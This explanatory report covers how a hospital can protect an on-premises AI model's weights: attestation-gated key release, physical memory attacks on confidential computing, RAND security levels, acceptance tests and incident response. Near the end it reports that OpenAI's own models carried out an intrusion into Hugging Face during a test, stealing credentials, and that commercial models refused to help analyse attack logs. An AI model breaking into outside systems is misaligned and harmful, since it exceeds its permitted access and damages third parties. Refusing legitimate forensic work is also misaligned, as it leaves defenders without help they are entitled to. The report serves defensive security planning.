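A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, under a program called a hypervisor. Normally the hypervisor can read all the virtual machine's memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two features of recent server processors, prevent this by encrypting that memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

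The GPU needs matching protection. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode encrypts its connection to the processor and, in a server with several GPUs, the connections between them. NVIDIA supports this for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers, which is more than the hospital's model needs.

Jain and colleagues explain that the hardware controls who may read the GPU's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. NVIDIA's article therefore overstates the protection inside the GPU when it describes models as cryptographically protected throughout their execution. An administrator's ordinary tools can't read the weights, but someone who could probe the memory or bypass the GPU's firmware could. Probing is difficult on an A100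 or H100 because the memory is in the same sealed package as the processor.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Attestation relies on measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and software a machine has loaded. The processor and the GPU each sign their measurements with a private key that originates in the chip. NVIDIA builds its key into the GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software. The vendor can check the signatures against the chip makers' certificates.

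The sequence below combines NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with the method of sealing the key in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights, signs the serving software, and gives the key broker a list of approved measurements.
2. The hospital stores the encrypted files and starts a confidential virtual machine with the vendor's software in it.
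3. The virtual machine asks for the key, and the broker replies with a nonce, a random number for this request only.
4. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair. The processor and GPU produce signed evidence that ties the nonce, the measurements and the temporary public key together.
5. The broker checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates, compares the measurements with its list, and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent.
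6. The broker encrypts the model's data key with the temporary public key, so only that virtual machine can open it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the GPU and begins to answer questions.

The nonce stops an administrator from recording a valid answer and sending it again later from a modified machine. The temporary key stops the administrator from forwarding fresh evidence from a genuine machine and collecting the model's key on another one.

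### When the broker refuses or nobody can reach it

The hospital will notice the broker mainly when something goes wrong. The table is based on NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| A measurement differs from the approved list | The broker withholds the key and the model doesn't start |
| The GPU isn't in confidential mode | Start-up, attestation or key release fails |
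| Certificate or revocation data are missing or out of date | Attestation fails before the broker releases anything |
| The broker or its HSM is down | The model doesn't start |
| The vendor disables the key | Decryption fails at the next start |

Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so a running model can keep working if the connection to the broker breaks. The hospital notices the broken connection when a server restarts. It could keep everything on site to avoid depending on an outside connection. In the virtual-machine edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the vendor puts its keys and release rules in a key service on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also allows a local cache for certificate data.

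But if the hospital's engineers controlled a key service in the hospital's building, they could approve their own modified software. The vendor or an independent company therefore has to administer the service, and an HSM should hold the wrapping key.

Firmware updates need planning for the same reason. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the hospital relaunch or replace a failed virtual machine in an emergency, but this never gives its staff the keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the broker withholds the key until the vendor has reviewed and registered the new measurement. If the hospital installs an urgent security patch on its own, it could lose access to the model at the next restart. Waiting three weeks for approval would leave its servers unpatched, so the contract should set a deadline for the vendor's review.

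### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA publishes two editions of its design, one for virtual machines and one for containers on a Kubernetes cluster. In the container edition, open-source software called Kata Containers puts each workload in its own small confidential virtual machine, so workloads no longer share the host's kernel. Another open-source component, Trustee, includes a service that checks the evidence, a store of approved measurements, and the key broker.

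NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party a role. Applied to the radiology model, the main ones are:

| Party | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Weights, serving software, release rules | The hospital's data stores and system logs |
| Hospital's clinical side | Who uses the model, what data go in, what the logs keep | Weights or keys |
| Hospital's IT department | Servers, firmware, storage, network | Weights, keys or decrypted memory |
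| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, key broker, HSM | Administration of the servers |

The design protects the weights from an administrator who reads memory, copies files from storage, searches Kubernetes for stored keys or attaches a debugging tool. NVIDIA says the design doesn't protect against flaws in the serving software, a malicious image from the vendor, a corrupt administrator of the key broker, side channels (clues such as timing or memory traffic), or physical attack. The hospital can still switch the model off.

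Flaws in the serving software are probably the easiest way in. An approved measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation's article warns that an approved program with an export function still has that function. SGLang, for example, has a function for sending weights between GPUs. If a vendor shipped an affected version with that function open, a hospital engineer could copy the whole model over the network, and every attestation check would pass. The attack on NEAR AI also ran inside a protected environment. The vendor should remove every function that loads, sends or replaces weights before building the image.

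The vendor's sealed software might send patient data out of the hospital. The hospital can't read the software's memory, but it controls the network. NVIDIA's template permits incoming requests only from an approved gateway, and outgoing connections only to the key broker, the software registry and a source of certificate data. The hospital should also cap the volume of data on the connection to the broker. A key request needs only kilobytes, so a limit of a few megabytes a day leaves little room for patient records.

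Logs can leak as well. NVIDIA recommends leaving prompts and answers out of them by default. For each request, it recommends recording the measurement, the version of the release rules and the broker's decision, which is enough to explain why a model didn't start.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A vendor with 20 customers may face 20 differently configured key brokers. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is a proposed common format for the brokers' release rules. The file identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving software and specifies the hardware evidence the broker must require. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the broker, both sign it. It can link to an OMS signature on the model.

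The broker has to know in advance which manifest to trust, as with the signing keys in CryptoTensors. Otherwise a hospital administrator could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with new keys and present it with the request.

WCM also requires the virtual machine to renew its permission at a set interval after start-up. If it can't, it must stop serving and erase the key. This lets a vendor cut off a customer who never restarts the server, but it makes the hospital more dependent on the connection. With a 24-hour interval, a cable cut on Friday evening would stop the model by Saturday evening. A week-long interval would give the hospital time for repairs, but it would also let a customer in breach of contract keep using the model for up to a week.

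Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, who wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's article, ran a small demonstration. The broker released a key when the software had the approved measurement and withheld it when the measurement changed. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested only the broker's decision to release or withhold the key.

The same is true of the public test suite. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* counts 91 cases, with 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. They cover signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. The suite uses made-up certificates instead of the chip makers' own and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence, so a broker could pass all 91 cases and still accept a forged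 GPU report. The suite also can't confirm that a production server erases the key from memory when permission lapses.

OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. It also reported that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is evidence that other people can reproduce the software, but not that a particular hospital's servers are set up correctly. The vendor needs to repeat the hardware test on the machines it will use. It should also expect changes to the format, which hadn't reached version 1.0.

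### The cost in speed

NVIDIA says a model in confidential mode can reach up to 98% of its normal performance. It tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, on a B300 server with Intel TDX and the SGLang serving program. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long. The table shows how much throughput (tokens per second) fell in confidential mode.

| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
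|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss was 4.9% with short prompts and 2.8% with long ones. "Up to 98%" therefore fairly describes a good result, but a buyer should plan for something nearer the worst result, 92.5%. At that rate, a workload that fills four servers would need 4 ÷ 0.925 = 4.3 servers.

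Most of the loss comes from the extra encryption each time the processor sends work to the GPU, so sending many small pieces of work adds more delay than sending a few large ones. NVIDIA's test included changes to SGLang and a supporting library that reduce this delay. A vendor that uses vLLM or an older SGLang could see a larger loss. NVIDIA lists the wait for the first token, which is the delay a radiologist at a screen would notice, among its measurements but leaves it out of the published table.

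Independent figures for the slowdown vary. Jain and colleagues cite Tan and Mi (2024), who tested the older H100, and Chrapek and colleagues (2025) for added delays of about 10–20%. *πCreds* (2026) cites research in which many language-model workloads slowed down very little, because they spend most of their time calculating on the GPU rather than moving data. The figures may differ partly because the studies used different hardware and because some measured delay and others throughput. Even a 20% delay would turn a ten-second draft into a twelve-second one, which the hospital could accept, so speed isn't a good reason to reject confidential computing here.

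### Offers in late 2026

On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude models in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Each installation serves only that customer or the partners it chooses. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku among the models, with Fable in a limited number of regions.

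This arrangement avoids much of the vendor's problem because the customer doesn't administer the servers. The hospital would have Claude in its building but no administrator account on the machines that run it, which isn't what most people mean by running a model themselves.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) promises that prompts and answers stay on hardware in the customer's data centre during processing, that Anthropic has no access to them, and that neither company trains models on them. AWS also promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning its own staff can't reach the data. Amazon is much less specific about the weights. Its main assurance is that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, which matters to Anthropic but gives outsiders little to check.

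Google announced in 2025 that it would offer Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software on machines at a customer's site. The offering would use NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and confidential computing. A buyer should settle in the contract whether its own staff, Google or a partner will administer those machines. The secrecy of the weights depends on attestation in every case, but if Google or a partner administers the machines, it also depends on keeping the buyer's staff out.

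NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes two more products. Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect the model's weights and the customer's data, and Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for speech models at regulated organisations. With any of these products, the hospital should ask who can log in to the host, who runs the key broker, and how long the model keeps working without a connection.

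### Physical attacks on protected memory

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to the inside of a server could defeat this protection cheaply. Three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek reported that the TEE.fail interposer costs less than $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts.

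*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the processors encrypt memory, which is with AES-XTS, the usual method for disk encryption, or a close relative. With the same key, the same data at the same memory address always produce the same encrypted bytes. In TEE.fail, an attacker who records the memory traffic can't read the data but can see when a value repeats. Watching for repeats while the processor performs a cryptographic calculation can reveal the secret key it uses. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

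| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | An interposer; DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | An interposer; DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | An interposer and control of the host's kernel; works on newer DDR5 memory | The key that certifies Intel TDX attestations; cryptographic keys from virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP |
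| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Software alone, on AMD's older Milan processors | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

An attestation key is more useful to a thief than a copy of one server's memory, because the thief can use it to make an ordinary, unprotected computer produce evidence that looks genuine. The broker finds a valid signature, an approved measurement and a fresh nonce, and releases the model's key to a machine whose memory the thief can read. Help Net Security notes that WCM can't distinguish a signature made by the chip from one made by someone who has extracted the key. TEE.fail demonstrates that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

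Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of what these products defend against, as does NVIDIA. *TEE Anchor* describes a robust fix as unlikely soon because it would require changing the processor's memory encryption. Intel once sold a version for personal computers that resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

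The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company, whose data centres have guards and whose customers never touch the servers. It is much harder to accept for a vendor whose model runs at a customer's site, because it leaves out the person the vendor worries about most. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes about three minutes. An outside thief would have serious difficulty getting both kernel control and a few minutes alone with an open server, but the hospital's own server administrator has both on any working day.

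The 2026 attack raises a different worry because it extracted the secret at the root of attestation without soldering or an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes running custom code on the security processor inside AMD's Milan chips to read out that secret. A vendor can respond by refusing to release keys to that generation of processors, but it can do this only for publicly known weaknesses.

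There are partial remedies. The vendor can accept evidence only from processors it registered before delivery, and investigate if one requests a key when it should already be running. It can also fit tamper-evident seals and inspect them. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, which works if that organisation is trustworthy. In this case the hospital is best placed to vouch for its server room, but the vendor is trying to protect the weights from the hospital.

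### Sealed racks, scrambled memory and contracts

If the vendor can't rely on the processor alone, it can try to keep the customer away from the machine. In a vendor-operated rack, the vendor holds every administrator account, locks the cabinet and fits alarms and cameras. Confidential computing inside the rack then limits what the vendor's own technicians can do, and a thief would have to break in before installing anything. AWS AI Factories is close to this arrangement. The drawback for the hospital is that it hosts machines that it can't patch or inspect and that the vendor's staff can connect to remotely. These machines belong on a separate network.

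In CloakLM, Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the weights in GPU memory. This is useful only in a rack that the vendor administers, where it would hinder somebody who taps the hardware from outside. On the hospital's own server, an administrator controls the host and could read the map needed to put the pieces back in order.

CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order, scatters each table of weights across memory in 2 MB pieces, and fills the connection between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic. In tests on GPUs with about 46 GB of memory, an attacker with a raw memory dump could rebuild up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the same attack could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

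The method didn't measurably slow the answers. It added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion, so it might add about 80 seconds for one with 70 billion. Jain and colleagues aim to make attacks harder, and they accept that attackers may adapt. The attack they defeated tried different orders of the pieces to find one that made the model work. If the vendor had started from a public model, a better attack might compare the pieces with that model. The test against tapping the connection was also limited, because it simulated the tap in software and used a small image classifier.

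Contracts are the cheapest alternative, and most vendors probably still depend on them. A contract can ban copying, give the vendor a right to inspect, and set a penalty large enough to discourage a hospital with a budget and a reputation to protect. It does much less to discourage an individual employee, such as the one who leaked Mistral's model.

At the opposite extreme, RAND's design for secure inference data centres calls for strict separation and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND considers the technology ready and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would be a problem for a hospital that wants a better radiology model every few months.

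| Arrangement | Against the customer's administrators | Against somebody who opens a server |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on the customer's servers | Strong, unless the serving software has a flaw | Weak |
| Confidential computing in a vendor-operated rack | Strong, as they have no accounts | Moderate: locks and alarms come first |
| CloakLM on the customer's servers | None | Little, as the customer controls the host |
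| CloakLM in a vendor-operated rack | Little beyond the rack's own controls | Some extra delay |
| Contract alone | Deterrence only | Deterrence only |
| RAND's data centre | Strong by design | Strong by design |

For the radiology model, confidential computing on the hospital's servers with a firm contract is probably enough. The hospital has little to gain from a stolen copy it could never openly use, and the vendor would lose licence fees if the model leaked. If a model could help somebody build a weapon, a leak could do harm beyond lost income, so the vendor should at least insist on operating the rack itself and should offer some customers only the online service.

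## Test the controls against the attacker they must stop

The hospital group can't tell whether its controls are good enough until it decides whom they have to stop. Permissions that stop a curious employee may not stop a criminal group with an engineer's password. The hospital group will probably have to run the tests itself. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations running open-weight models themselves may have to supply controls that an AI provider would otherwise handle.

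### Five classes of attacker

The usual scale for this choice comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These fall into nine categories and range from bribery and exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skills and resources, and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state might have more than 80%.

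Each of RAND's five security levels is a set of measures intended to stop one class of attacker, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access log; basic encryption |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only; penetration test by an outside firm |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two-person approval; two independent layers of defence |
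| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The hospital tests against Level 3 attackers because its most likely thieves, a disgruntled employee and criminals who would threaten to publish patient text, both belong to the third class. Level 2 would be a poor choice because it leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A foreign state is less likely to steal the model, since it would learn far more from the hospital's patient records than from a model that has memorised a few of them.

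### What Level 3 asks of a hospital

In August 2026, RAND published its 262 Level 3 controls, which it adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They are meant to counter 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. Introducing them all in the planned six to 12 months would mean adding five to ten a week.

Level 3 isn't designed to stop states, and even leading AI companies may not have reached it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two unnamed people placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said neither company fully meets Level 3 and that stopping China would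 take much more. A hospital that claimed full Level 3 protection would be claiming better security than these companies reportedly have, even though RAND wrote the scale for AI companies.

RAND considered on-premises deployment in 2024, but some of its Level 3 measures fit a hospital badly. One is a security team of two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, which would be 300 people for a hospital group with 6,000 employees. Another limits how much researchers can take out of a secure environment, for example to 400 KB an hour. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind. At 400 KB an hour, copying out the hospital's 140 GB model would take 40 years, but copying out its adapter would take only 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

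The most serious mismatch is that the 2024 framework covers only theft, not tampering, so a hospital could adopt all of Level 3 and still serve a model with an altered template. RAND's shorter list of 19 controls for the weights of deployed models, which includes hashes, signatures, backups and network segmentation, is a more realistic start for a hospital or a bank. The hospital can add the Level 3 measures against insiders, such as two-person approval and an attack exercise in which the testers have employee passwords.

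### NIST's overlays and the rules that bind

NIST is preparing its own selections of SP 800-53 controls, called overlays, for AI systems. It plans five, for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, uses the US administration's new term for AI. Its 20 October 2026 update listed a concept paper and an outline but no public draft of any overlay.

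That outline (NIST, 2026) covers predictive AI, not language models like the hospital's. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The hospital has no reason to wait for the overlays, which NIST says will be optional.

The HIPAA Security Rule requires US hospitals to protect electronic health information on computer systems in general, so it covers a hospital's model weights if they contain such information. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) write in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework, that if a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the information is now part of the model. On this strict view, the fine-tuned model needs the same protection as the patient letters.

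A proposed revision of the HIPAA security rule would require encryption, multifactor authentication, network segmentation and annual penetration tests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The US health department had planned to finish the revision in May 2026 but has delayed it to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine suspects in *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) that only some of the proposals will survive, probably the less controversial ones. The existing rule remains fully enforceable, as Clark Hill notes in *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027*. Banks, and hospitals in other countries, need to ask their own regulators the same question about their weights.

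### Twelve acceptance tests

In each test, someone attempts what a control is supposed to prevent. Tests that alter or replace files use a separate copy of the release and a test server with the same scripts and settings as the live servers.

| Control | Attempt | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Open a weight file from an ordinary staff account, then from another container on a GPU server | Permission denied both times | Error messages; storage log |
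| Read-only storage | Create and rename a file in the live folder from the serving account | The storage system refuses | Error messages; folder listing before and after |
| Separate networks | Connect to the storage from an office computer; call a weight-transfer function through the gateway | No connection; the server refuses the call | Firewall and server logs |
| Signature check | Change one byte in the test copy and load it | The server refuses to load it | Both hashes; loading log |
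| Version check | Restore an earlier signed version and load it | The server rejects it as out of date | Version numbers; loading log |
| Key service | Restart one server with the key service offline | The model stays down until the service returns | Start-up log; times |
| Backup encryption | Mount a backup without the key, then restore it with the offline key | Unreadable the first time; a working model the second | Output of both attempts; time to restore |
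| Outgoing limit and alert | Send a marked 2 GB file to an outside machine that the hospital owns | The firewall stops it and somebody responds within 15 minutes | Bytes received; times of first byte, alert and response |
| Export approval | Request an export and approve it from the same account | The export program refuses | Its log |
| Ports | Plug a USB drive into a GPU server and try to start the server from it | The server ignores the drive | Photograph of the screen; firmware settings |
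| Decoy folder | Open the decoy | The on-call manager gets a phone call | Time of the call |
| Attestation of a vendor's model | Start the model with modified serving software | The broker withholds the key | Broker's log |

A refusal counts as a pass only if the same attempt succeeds from an account that is allowed to make it. If the tester mistypes the folder's name, the staff account gets an error even if the control is broken. The tester should therefore run the same command from the serving account and confirm that the file opens.

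The one-byte test can also mislead if the tester changes an encrypted file, because decryption fails and the server stops before it checks the signature. To test the signature check, the tester has to decrypt the copy, change the byte, encrypt the file again with the data key and try to load it. At Level 3, RAND likewise has testers examine each of the two layers of defence separately and count the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. The tester should repeat the test with one byte changed in the chat template, with a file missing, and with an extra file in the folder.

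If a server starts while the key service is offline, it has a key or an unencrypted copy of the model somewhere. Restarting only one of the four servers, at a quiet hour, keeps the clinical service running during this test.

The marked file should contain random bytes with a recorded hash, because real weights could carry patient text outside the hospital. The tester first sends the file directly to the outside machine, and the firewall should block this transfer completely. The tester then sends it through the gateway, where the transfer should stop at the daily limit of 1 GB. A third attempt with 50 MB shows whether a transfer well below the limit, as a careful thief might make, triggers the alert. The tester records the time until a person cuts the connection, because even an alert that arrives within two minutes is no use if nobody reads it.

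Even if testers can't open a backup without its key, attackers may later break its encryption. Daily Sabah reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a significant threat to encryption, although it added in a joint statement with other US officials that the risk was not immediate and widespread. The hospital should record which encryption and signature methods each file uses, so that it knows what to replace if one fails.

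### Which failures block a release

Suppose version 8 of the hospital's model is ready and the first run of the tests produces six failures.

| Failure | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring container can read the live weights | Its settings give it the whole storage share | Repair the live service today |
| A server loads a model with a changed chat template | The script checks only the safetensors files | Blocks release |
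| A server loads version 6 | Nobody has set up the version check | Blocks release |
| One server starts without the key service | An engineer left a decrypted copy on its drive | Keep that server out of use until it passes |
| Nobody responds to the marked file for 14 hours | The alert goes to a shared mailbox | Can wait a week |
| One server starts from a USB drive | A repair reset its firmware settings | Can wait until the next maintenance day |

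A control's failure should block the release if it lets an unauthorized person copy or change the model and no other control that has passed its own test prevents this.

Holding back version 8 wouldn't solve the first problem, because version 7 is already running with the same permissions. The engineers should remove the container's access the same day and search the storage log for anything it has read. The hospital should treat any unexplained read as a possible theft.

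The template failure blocks the release because an altered template would reach users at the next restart. The repair is a small change to make the script check every file in the signed manifest. Version 6 gave wrong doses for children, so a server that accepts it endangers patients. Storing the hash of version 8's manifest on all four servers takes perhaps an hour and is enough for the release to go ahead. The weekly signed statement of the current version can follow next month.

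Fixing the slow alert can wait because the outgoing limit passed its test. In 14 hours a thief could take at most 2 GB of the 140 GB model, even if the daily allowance reset halfway through. The adapter would be stolen, but even a one-minute alert would come too late to prevent that. Somebody should check the outgoing total every morning until the engineers redirect the alert.

The USB failure can also wait, because someone who booted the server from a USB drive would still lack the credential for the key service. The server's TPM does not release that credential to an unfamiliar operating system. The testers need to confirm this on that server before they accept the delay.

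The hospital's second approver can decide which failures can wait, but the engineer who built the release shouldn't. The approver should record each postponed failure with an owner, a repair date and whatever protects the model in the meantime. If a failure isn't repaired by its date, it blocks the next release.

After each repair, the tester repeats the test. The byte-change and old-version tests are easy to automate and should run at every release. The others can run every three months and after any change to the servers, storage or network.

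### What only an outside attack exercise can show

Passing all twelve tests shows only that those particular attempts failed on one day. The people who chose the attempts also built the defences, so they probably overlooked the same things both times. Real attackers also combine weaknesses in ways that none of the twelve tests would reveal. For example, an intruder might use a desktop-support password to take over an engineer's workstation, wait for the engineer to log in to the release machine, and publish an altered model that the second approver signs off as routine.

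An independent team can look for such a path because it chooses its own route. RAND recommends an outside penetration test even at Level 2. At Level 3, the team should have a record of finding and exploiting flaws, and should receive the system's design, its code, employee credentials and any other access that would help it test another part of the system. Giving the team passwords tests the insider threat directly and saves the hospital from paying for two weeks of attempts to steal one.

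The hospital could ask the team to steal a decoy file the size of the adapter and to make a test server load a model with a harmless change. Neither task requires access to patient text or the live model. The team would start from an ordinary employee's account and, if that fails, continue from an infrastructure engineer's. Its report should include what the hospital's staff noticed and when.

If the team succeeds, the hospital learns of a complete path to its weights and can see where to block it. The hospital learns less from a failed attempt, because a criminal group isn't limited to two weeks and may have more skilled people.

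### Cost, and the objection about paperwork

If each of the 262 Level 3 controls takes half a day a year to document, the work would fill 131 working days, more than half of one engineer's year in a team of two. Running the twelve tests every three months would take eight working days a year if both engineers spend a day on them each time. An outside exercise costs extra, and few hospitals could pay for an elite team every year, but a hospital that already buys an annual penetration test can add the two goals to it.

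Critics object that long control lists reward paperwork. An auditor can confirm that the hospital has a signing policy without discovering that the script skips the template. *SAFE-AI* gives assessors more than 30 pages of questions and answers, but interviews don't solve this problem, because an engineer who mistakenly believes that the signature covers every file will give a wrong answer in good faith.

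RAND acknowledged the problem in 2024, warning that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs. It described its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also warned that people can follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure. RAND later studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, to find ways to strengthen security at AI companies. According to The Free Press Journal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

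A list helps the hospital find what it forgot, though the objection is right about lists that nobody tests. Without one, for example, few engineers would think to attack their own key backup and so discover that one of the three people holding a share has left. To keep the list short, Kressel and colleagues suggest starting from the threats to each part of the system and selecting controls that address them. The hospital can then add a column for the date when someone last tried and failed to get past each control, and write the next tests for the controls that have no date.

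## Respond when weights have been stolen or altered

When the hospital group finds signs of an intruder, it first has to establish whether that person read the weight files, wrote to them, or both. If the weights were stolen, the group urgently needs to stop more data from leaving and work out whom the contents could harm. If they were altered, it urgently needs to stop staff from using the model and find the answers the model got wrong.

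### Read, written or both

| Record | Sign of reading | Sign of writing | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage log | Reads outside a planned restart | A write, rename or deletion outside a release | Copies from a server's memory |
| Key service log | A key release without a planned restart | None | A key copied from a running server |
| Hashes, compared with an offline manifest | None | A changed, missing or extra file | Changes in memory; a file changed and then put back |
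| Firewall totals | More outgoing data than the answers explain | None | Copies on a drive |
| Signing log in the HSM | None | A signature nobody approved | Changes without a new signature |

If the firewall totals show that 0.5 GB more than usual left the site, a thief who used the network doesn't have the full 140 GB model but may well have the adapter. An intruder with administrator rights on a GPU server could both copy and alter the weights, so the hospital should assume both happened until the records rule one out.

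In July 2026, after an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, Hugging Face reported on access and tampering separately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, and said the company had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Verification is the stronger claim, because tampering can go unnoticed when logs are incomplete, whereas a comparison with trusted hashes shows that the files are intact now.

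OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that Hugging Face had to correct its account of the attack's duration, which was about four and a half days in all, including two and a half inside its own systems. Investigators need an accurate duration to know which logs to search.

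Hugging Face analysed the actions with AI, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The hospital could prepare a second model for this job. It shouldn't use the clinical model, because the intruder may have altered it.

### If somebody copied the weights

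1. **Stop the outflow.** Block the affected server's outgoing connections at the firewall and disable the account the intruder used. Leave the server switched on, because a restart erases its memory.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the server's memory, its drive and all the logs to encrypted storage. The memory copy contains the decrypted model, so it belongs in the inventory.
3. **Establish whether the thief can open the copy.** Files from shared storage are encrypted, and the key service's log shows who received the key. Files from a GPU server's memory are already readable.
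4. **Replace exposed keys and credentials.** Include every password and access key that the intruder could have read, even those that have nothing to do with the model.
5. **Assess the personal data in the weights.** The extraction test that the hospital ran before the theft gives a first estimate.
6. **Notify** the authorities, patients and business partners who are entitled to know.
7. **Watch for the model's reappearance** on model-sharing sites and behind online services.

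Credentials need to be replaced before the full investigation is finished, because a thief may test a stolen key within half an hour. In the second case that Wiz traced, according to Infobae, what looked like a resale operation was using the key a week later and made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours. An old key therefore still needs to be replaced even if a week has passed since the theft with no sign of misuse.

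### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) gives most of the dates below. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) gives the date of the first bulletin, and *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers’ personal information in third-party breach* (Hindustan Times) gives Uber's dates.

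| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers unauthorised use of its internal credentials |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and informs Uber, a customer |
| 13 October | Uber confirms that the intruder reached its data |
| 23–24 October | Intruders break into a cloud provider and reach Fireworks' development machines from there |
| 2 November | Fireworks informs Notion, another customer, of the incident |
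| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have accessed its customers' data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an updated bulletin |

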